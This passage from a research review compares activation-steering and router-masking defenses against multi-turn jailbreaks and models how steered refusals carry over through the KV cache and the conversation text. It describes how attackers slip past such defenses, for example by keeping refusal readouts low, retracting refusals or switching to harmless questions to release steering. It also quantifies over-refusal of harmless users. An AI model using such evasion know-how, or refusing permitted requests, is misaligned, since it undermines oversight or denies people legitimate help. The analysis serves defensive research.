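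The gate opened for 76.5 percent of harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 80.6 percent on Qwen2.5 7B. The other published figures imply that it also opened for about 2 percent of harmless prompts on Llama and 0.6 percent on Qwen. Averaging over layers made the gate open less often. A version that read a single layer opened for nearly every input on Qwen.

Kwon and colleagues also found that CAST's condition, set with the original search procedure, classified many math problems as harmful. Llama's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 74.6 to 0.4 percent with CAST, compared with 74.3 percent with ALTSTEER. CAST had rarely caused refusals of harmless prompts in Lee and colleagues' own tests, so a condition that works well on one set of harmless prompts can evidently fail almost completely on another.

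### From refusal to redirection

Once the gate is open, ALTSTEER adds two vectors. One is the refusal vector, and the other comes from the contrast between refusals that offer an explanation and a safe alternative and refusals that don't. The researchers remove the part of this second vector that lies along the refusal vector. At token $i$ of a reply that can have at most $T$ tokens, the strengths are

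$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right).$$

For Llama, the initial strengths are 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative, and the maximum length is 512 tokens. By token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. This schedule is meant to produce a reply that starts by refusing and then offers something useful.

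On four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4 to 61.1 percent. The share of alternatives that contained harmful information rose from 8.6 to 18.0 percent. Since Llama also offered far more alternatives, the share of all harmful prompts that got an unsafe one rose from about 2 to 13 percent. Redirection may be better for harmless users than a flat refusal, but it gives the model more chances to reveal something harmful.

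ALTSTEER also didn't make the model refuse more often. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, Llama's refusal rate was 93.5 percent without steering and 92.3 percent with it. This is probably because the gate opens when the hidden state already resembles a refusal, so ALTSTEER mostly improves replies that would have been refusals anyway.

Like any probe along the refusal direction, the gate will therefore tend to miss a gradual jailbreak that works by keeping the refusal readout low.

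Kwon and colleagues tested the gate in a multi-turn setting by placing a harmless, related exchange before a harmful prompt. The gate still opened for most of the harmful prompts. But the final prompt in such a test is as openly harmful as it would be alone, so the result shows the effect of added context and leaves open whether the gate would respond to harmful intent spread over several messages.

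### Steering the choice of experts

MASCing (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has no trigger, but it was tested on more multi-turn attacks than ALTSTEER was. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. A router scores every expert, and the highest-scoring experts process the token. MASCing changes these scores, which indirectly changes the hidden states.

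The change is a fixed table of numbers, called a mask. If $g_{t,l}$ is the list of scores for token $t$ at layer $l$, the router uses

$$g'_{t,l} = g_{t,l} + \alpha\,\sigma_l\,\hat{S}_l.$$

Here $\hat{S}_l$ is the mask for that layer, and $\sigma_l$ is how much the layer's scores normally vary. The mask is zero for most experts, but raises the scores of some and lowers those of others. It applies only to the prompt's tokens, because early tests showed no benefit from also steering the reply.

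To find the mask, te Lintelo and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the router's scores whether the model would respond safely. They then searched for a sparse change to the scores that made the network predict a safe response. The training examples included harmful requests that the model had refused outright and MHJ conversations up to the model's first harmful reply.

These two groups differ in length as well as outcome, so the network could have learned to recognize long conversations. The researchers tested the finished mask by moving its values to other experts in the same layers. On both models used for this check, the rearranged mask gave slightly less protection than no steering. MASCing's effect therefore depends on which experts the mask favors, regardless of how the network identified them.

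In tests with scripted attack messages, the share of conversations without a harmful reply rose from 52.5 to 83.9 percent, averaged over seven models. In live Crescendo attacks on three of the models, the share of harmful goals for which the attacker got no harmful reply rose from 30.7 to 74.3 percent. The attacker knew the model had a mask but not what the mask contained. The same three models had averaged 86.0 percent in the scripted test, so the protection was weaker when the attacker could respond to the model.

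The 43.6-point gain against Crescendo is much larger than the 15 to 24 points for the difference objects. However, the two studies used different models, attackers and judges, and the unsteered models in the MASCing test already resisted far more attacks. Neither result shows that steering the router works better than steering hidden states in the same model.

MASCing's mask is active whether or not anyone is attacking, so it also affects responses to harmless questions. The models refused 3.3 percentage points more of a set of ordinary reasoning questions, and their accuracy on three general tests fell by an average of 3.8 points. The researchers had chosen the strongest protection that kept side effects within 5 points, so a lower limit might have given fewer refusals and less protection.

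The steered models often stayed on the user's topic without supplying the harmful part, which suggests that redirection doesn't always require a separate vector for alternatives. For future work, te Lintelo and colleagues propose masks that adapt to each prompt or token. Such a mask could stay off in most conversations, but it would again require detecting the attack.

### Steering with LAD as the trigger

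Kulkarni instead starts with LAD, a detector for gradual attacks, and proposes correcting the model's hidden states when it fires, but this correction is untested. The direction in which the hidden states move varies between attacks, so LAD's movement features mainly measure how far they move. An alarm therefore doesn't indicate which vector to add or subtract.

Kulkarni does suggest a way to separate movement caused by intent from movement caused by the topic. It requires a harmless conversation on the same topic as the attack, and subtracts one movement from the other:

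$$\Delta_t^{\text{intent}} = \Delta_t^{\text{attack}} - \Delta_t^{\text{control}}.$$

In principle, a designer could average this difference over many matched pairs and subtract the result from the hidden state after an alarm. But if attacks move the state in different directions, the differences could largely cancel out. It might be better to use LAD only to trigger the steering and to steer with a separate vector, such as one trained on a constitution.

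### Untested combinations

The table compares the main steering methods with LAD's proposal. Costs are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Signal | When it steers | Multi-turn attack test | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Similarity to a condition vector | When a prompt meets the condition | None | 1.4 more refusals on Hermes 2 Pro; almost total loss of math accuracy in a later test |
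| Refusal direction | None | Always | Live | 10.1 more XSTest refusals |
| Difference object (hidden states) | Learned readings at each token | When a reading is positive | Live | 20.8 more XSTest refusals |
| Difference object (weights) | None | Always | Live | 19.3 more XSTest refusals |
| ALTSTEER | Similarity to refusal | When the average is above zero | Gate only, with an openly harmful last prompt | 0 to 1.6 less XSTest compliance |
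| MASCing | None | Always, on prompt tokens | Scripted and live | 3.3 more refusals; 3.8 lower accuracy |
| LAD with steering | Hidden state and its movement | When a turn scores above 0.5 | Replayed, detection only | False alarms in 2.4% to 4.0% of conversations; steering cost unknown |

None of these methods combines a trigger trained on gradual attacks with steering in a live conversation, but their separate results allow a rough estimate of how many extra refusals the combination would cause in harmless conversations. Suppose the trigger wrongly flags 2.4 percent of harmless conversations, and steering raises the refusal rate by 20.8 percentage points. If steering affected the flagged conversations as it affects XSTest prompts, only about 0.5 percent of harmless conversations would get an extra refusal. The rate could be higher for people who often discuss sensitive subjects.

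The trigger can't add much protection, though. If a steering method stops few Crescendo attacks when it is always on, turning it on later will probably stop no more. The difference objects' gains of 15 to 24 points are therefore a rough upper limit on what a triggered version could gain at the tested strength.

A triggered defense could try stronger steering because it would affect fewer harmless users, but stronger steering doesn't always protect better. When te Lintelo and colleagues varied the strength of MASCing on Qwen3-30B, 89.2 percent of scripted conversations had no harmful reply at $\alpha = 1.75$. At $\alpha = 2$, only 23.1 percent did, less than half the rate without any steering.

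## What a steered reply does to the turns that follow

No published experiment appears to have switched safety steering on late in a conversation, switched it off again and measured the next few turns. The available evidence is indirect and comes from models steered toward a topic or trait over many turns, and from studies of ordinary refusals. A steered reply very probably affects later turns, but it is unclear by how much, or whether it makes the next alarm more or less likely.

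### The text route and the cache route

If steering makes the hotel chatbot refuse at turn four, the words of the refusal join the history, and the model processes them at turn five like any other text. Steering can affect later turns this way in every chatbot, including one that discards all its internal states between turns.

The other route runs through the KV cache. The model computes each token's key and value from its hidden state, so steering changes them too. At the layer where the system adds $\alpha v$, the key of reply token $i$ becomes

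$$k_i' = W_K\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i + \alpha v),$$

where $W_K$ is a learned matrix and Norm rescales the hidden state. The token's value changes in the same way, as do its keys and values in the layers above. If the system keeps them, the tokens of turn five attend to them even though steering is now off. If the system rebuilds the cache by running the unsteered model over the transcript, only the words of the refusal remain. A service that clears the caches of idle users could therefore respond differently to the same next message depending on how long the user took to send it.

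To separate the two routes, researchers would need four versions of the same conversation:

| Version | Reply in the history | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Written without steering | Built without steering |
| Text only | Written under steering | Rebuilt without steering |
| Cache only | Written without steering | Built by running that reply through the steered model |
| Both | Written under steering | Kept |

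Researchers would send the same next message in all four versions of the conversation with steering off, then compare refusals, harmful answers and probe scores. Suppose the model refuses that message 10 percent of the time with neither route, 40 percent with the text alone and 15 percent with the cache alone. If the effects add up, it should refuse 45 percent of the time with both. A much higher rate would mean that the routes reinforce each other. No published study seems to have run the full comparison.

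### Evidence that steering stays in the cache

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, effectively ran the cache-only version for a different purpose. They fixed the text of a first exchange and steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B toward one of nine concepts, such as death or programming, while it built its cache for that text. Then they removed the steering and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept.

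With a prompt that explained how such information could pass through the cache, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent after steering and 0.8 percent without it. The words were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the cache. Without the explanation, the probability barely changed (0.3 percent after steering and 0.2 percent without it). The model also picked several of the concepts from a list far more often than chance, so the cache carried some information about which concept was used.

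For a defense, the control questions matter more than the question about injection. Steering left in the cache changed answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the change was up to 8.0 points on questions without a clear answer and up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong. Leftover steering might therefore have little effect on a request the model would clearly answer or refuse, but change the response to a borderline one. Gradual attacks consist largely of borderline requests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test a refusal vector, however. They also steered the user's message as well as the reply, across 22 layers, which probably leaves a stronger trace than steering a reply at one layer.

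*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) accepts that the effects persist but argues that this doesn't prove the model recognizes them. A defense doesn't require that recognition, because the effects can change the next reply without it.

Deliberate edits to the cache support the idea that a trace can affect later text. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), a single change to the prompt's keys and values affected the tokens generated afterward. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changed only the values and still steered two models without loss of coherence. These edits were designed to steer later text, whereas the trace of a steered refusal is a by-product and may be weaker.

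Another experiment suggests that much of the trace is the added vector itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, this removed the effect on the task unless the subtraction came late in the network, so the model had not quickly turned the vector into a change that could last without it. However, the test covered only a single pass through the layers and did not follow the effect into another turn.

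### Steering kept on for 20 turns

A latched defense keeps steering after the alarm, so its replies could get worse as the conversation goes on. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for steering toward topics. They steered Qwen3-8B toward one of five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, at every turn of a 20-turn conversation. They ran 30 conversations for each method, with scripted follow-up questions that referred back to earlier replies.

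Their own method starts from the difference between a concept's mean hidden state $\mu_t$ and the average $\mu_G$ of all the concepts' means. It then keeps only part of that difference:

$$v_t = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G).$$

The projection $P_t$ retains directions in which the target concept varies much more than other concepts do. This is meant to remove incidental features, such as writing style, that would otherwise enter the text along with the concept. Contrastive activation addition, an older method, uses the whole difference between two groups' means.

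A language model judged whether each reply included the concept and whether it was fluent. The table compares three-turn averages from the start and end of the conversations.

| Method | Includes the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
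| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

With a system prompt, the model gradually dropped the topic but still wrote well. With contrastive activation addition, it stayed on topic about as often as before but fell into repetition loops. Xenos and colleagues chose the steering strengths on the first turn, and a strength that works for one reply can evidently be too high over twenty replies.

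One possible reason, given in *KV Cache Steering*, is that repeated additions to the hidden states can build up over layers and tokens. Repetitive text in the history could also encourage more repetition. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Xenos and colleagues kept the cache and applied new steering at every turn.

The result is only indirect evidence about safety steering, because including a topic in every reply is a different task from refusing a harmful request. But Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction in much the same way that vectors are built in contrastive activation addition, so a latched defense that uses such a direction should pass a test on long conversations before anyone relies on it.

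Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to safety in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. The honesty conversations had five turns, in which a simulated user asked about a failure that the assistant was supposed to conceal. In the compassion conversations, a simulated user sought emotional support over ten turns.

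Adding the same vector to every token made the models repeat themselves, both within a reply and from one reply to the next. Two selective methods caused much less repetition and still maintained honesty or compassion. They leave a token alone if its position $\rho$ along the steering direction is above a threshold $m$. Below the threshold, one method moves the token to a fixed target $s$, and the other reflects it across the threshold:

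$$\rho' = s \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho' = 2m - \rho.$$

With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, the first rule moves tokens at 1.9 and 1 to 5, while the second moves them to 2.1 and 3, respectively. Both rules resemble activation capping, except that they push the token past the threshold. A latched defense could similarly keep steering enabled on later turns but add nothing to tokens that already look safe.

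### Steering that starts in the middle

Herbster and colleagues steered from the first reply, as did Xenos and colleagues, but a triggered defense has to change the model's behavior after a long unsteered history. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a comparable change in style. They changed the required style partway through dialogues of 8, 16 or 24 turns and scored how much better the later replies fit the new style than the old one.

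The study compared an ordinary prompt, contrastive activation addition and its own method, which adds entries containing written guidance to the cache. All three scored lower in the 24-turn dialogues than on average. Activation addition scored 0.497 on Qwen3-30B, compared with an average of 0.526, and 1.380 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.554. A long history may therefore make the model somewhat harder to redirect. The declines are modest, though, and changing the tone of a supportive chat may be easier or harder than stopping an attack that has nearly succeeded.

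### What a refusal does to later replies

A steered refusal leaves the same kind of text in the history as an ordinary one, so studies of unsteered models offer some evidence about how that text affects later replies. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models series of related questions from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models may refuse. On average, the models refused 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 33 percent of the time after an answer.

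Much of this 57-point gap probably exists because neighboring questions were similar, so a model that refused one had reason to refuse the next. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Simhi and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied only what came before it. The published rates imply that the model refused 17 percentage points more often after a refusal than after an answer on SORRY-Bench, and 5 points more often on Do-Not-Answer, a similar set. A refusal therefore seems to make the next one more likely, but by much less than 57 points. The effect also weakened when the researchers shuffled the topics, so an attacker might reduce it by changing the subject for a turn.

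In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models over whole conversations, using 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. A simulated user then followed up, for example by explaining the purpose or objecting to the refusal. A judge rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and each conversation's score was its highest rating.

When users explained themselves, conversations ended with an average harm score of 3.0 to 3.3, whether the first reply withheld everything, gave a little useful information or gave a lot. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a hard refusal at the start offers no lasting safety advantage. But in their regression, first-turn safety predicted the safety of the whole conversation, with a coefficient of 0.56.

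The results are compatible because the convergence result groups first replies by usefulness, while the regression uses their harmfulness. A flat refusal and a careful partial answer differ greatly in usefulness but can be equally safe.

The scoring also creates part of the regression's link between first-turn safety and the conversation's outcome, because each conversation is scored by its highest-rated reply, including the first. Suppose two conversations have first replies rated 1 and 4, and the highest later rating in both is 3. The conversations score 3 and 4, so first-turn safety predicts the outcome even if the later replies are identical. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a safe first reply makes later replies safer.

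Neither result involves steering or real attackers, but an attacker can invent the explanations that Zheng and colleagues' harmless users gave. With those explanations, the share of conversations containing a reply rated 4 or higher rose from 7.9 percent at the first turn to 12.2 percent overall for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4 to 65.0 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. How long a single steered refusal protects a conversation therefore probably depends heavily on the model.

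### Refusals that repeat

If the system adds the same vector at every turn, the model may give much the same refusal each time. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in unsteered chatbots as refusal looping. In its example, a user argues that stealing from a store is harmless because the store has insurance. The chatbot says that it cannot encourage illegal behavior, the user objects, and the chatbot repeats the sentence word for word.

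Such breakdowns became more common as the simulated users became more emotional. However, these users escalated on a fixed schedule whatever the chatbot said, so the simulation can't show that the refusals provoked them. The models were also older, including Llama 2 and GPT-4o.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) proposes that users may take an occasional refusal as caution but a series of them as incompetence. If so, when latched steering makes a model repeatedly refuse a harmless user, the damage could grow faster than the number of refused questions.

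Asking again often doesn't help when the refusal comes from the model itself. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took harmless prompts that six models had refused and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, about 2 to 15 percent of the prompts got both a refusal and an answer. These shares are rough because the judges often disagreed on borderline replies. A refusal caused only by a false alarm should be easier to reverse, since the unsteered model would have answered, but only if steering has stopped and the earlier refusal doesn't influence the new reply too strongly.

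### How steering changes the next probe reading

Both routes can change the next probe reading. Take a linear probe's score before squashing, $z = w \cdot h + b$. If the cache leaves an amount $r$ of the steering vector $v$ in the next hidden state, the score becomes

$$z' = z + r\,(w \cdot v).$$

If $r$ is 2 and $w \cdot v$ is 0.5, the trace raises the score by 1 even though the user has done nothing more suspicious. If $w \cdot v$ is negative, the trace lowers the score, and the probe may miss the next step of an attack. If $w \cdot v$ is zero, the trace has no direct effect on the score.

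The overlap could be a particular problem for ALTSTEER, which starts steering when the hidden state resembles a refusal and then moves it further in that direction. If some of that shift remains on the next turn, it could trigger steering again. Simhi and colleagues found a small carryover from refusals even without steering. When a model refused one question and answered the next, its hidden state moved on average only 94 percent of the angle between typical refusals and typical answers on SORRY-Bench, and 81 percent on Do-Not-Answer. They measured this at the first token of the answer, so the carryover might differ for a probe applied to the user's message.

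The words of the refusal can also change the score in either direction. A detector trained on scripts like LAD's sample attack might associate any refusal with an attack and raise the score. But a refusal may also prompt the user to return to harmless questions, which would rightly lower the score. An attacker can also switch to harmless questions to get the steering turned off.

In detectors that use accumulated drift, a refusal and the return to harmless questions both add to the drift, so the defense's own intervention moves the detector closer to another alarm.

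A designer could avoid the cache effect by giving the probe a separate, unsteered cache built from the transcript. The system would then have to process every steered reply twice, and the refusal's words would still affect the probe's reading. To account for that, the probe's training data would need conversations in which both attackers and harmless users continue after a steered refusal.

### One-shot, latched and decaying steering

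The feedback also determines how long steering should last. In an invented example, a score starts at 1, rises by 1 after each answered turn and triggers steering at 4. It falls by 3 after a refusal, but never below zero. We assume that full-strength steering always produces a refusal.

One-shot steering affects only the turn that triggered it. Latched steering here lasts until the conversation ends. Decaying steering starts at full strength and halves each turn, and the model refuses while the strength is at least half of full strength. The table shows the score at each of 12 turns.

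| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Turns refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4, 8, 12 |
| Latched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 to 12 |
| Decaying | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4, 5, 10, 11 |

One-shot steering gives an attacker three answered turns after every refusal. That may be enough for attacks that need only their last few messages, as many did when Wei and colleagues shortened them. Decaying steering delays the next attempt but also leaves gaps. Only latched steering stops the attack for the rest of the conversation, though the attacker can still open a new one.

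A release condition can undo that protection. A latch that releases when the score drops below 2 will release at turn five, because the refusal itself lowered the score to 1. The latched rule then behaves exactly like the one-shot rule, although nothing suggests that the attacker has given up.

Feedback in the opposite direction would be just as bad. If each refusal raised the score by 1 instead of lowering it, one-shot steering would trigger again at every turn from four to twelve and refuse as often as the latched rule.

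Suppose the probe flags a harmless user at turn four because of one odd phrase, and the score otherwise stays at 1. The model then refuses one question under one-shot steering, two under decaying steering and nine under latched steering. If this happened in 24 of every 1,000 harmless conversations, the model would wrongly refuse 24, 48 and 216 questions respectively. Decaying steering might also make a few later answers vaguer without refusing them, which the user could easily miss.

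A nurse who asks about overdoses throughout the conversation might produce the same rising score as the attacker. The model would refuse three of her twelve questions under one-shot steering, four under decaying steering and nine under latched steering. Explaining her work could help under the first two rules. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, each clarifying message gave users about 10 percentage points more of the information they needed, whereas objecting to a refusal tended to make the next reply less useful. An explanation would not help under a latch strong enough to force a refusal every time.

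Xenos and colleagues suggest that steering might need to decay in conversations longer than 20 turns, but they didn't test this. The safest rate of decay would depend on how much of each refusal carries over to later turns, which is still unknown.

### Attacks that delete the refusal

Live Crescendo tests often can't measure how a refusal affects the next reply, because the attacker can retract the refused message and remove the exchange from the conversation. Ozmen and Majumdar, for example, allowed up to two retractions per attack. If the system also deletes the matching cache entries, the refusal can't influence later replies through either the conversation text or the cache.

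Lowet and Kurzeja's attack success rates can't isolate the after-effects either, because their always-on steering left no later unsteered turn to examine.

Researchers could measure the after-effects of a triggered refusal by running each live attack in two ways. In one, the attacker would have to continue from the refusal, and in the other, the attacker could remove it and start again from the previous turn. With steering off until the next alarm, the difference in the number of harmful answers between the two would show how much the refusal protects later turns when it stays in the conversation. Harmless conversations would need to be run both ways too, because a user flagged by mistake can also remove the refusal if the service allows message editing.
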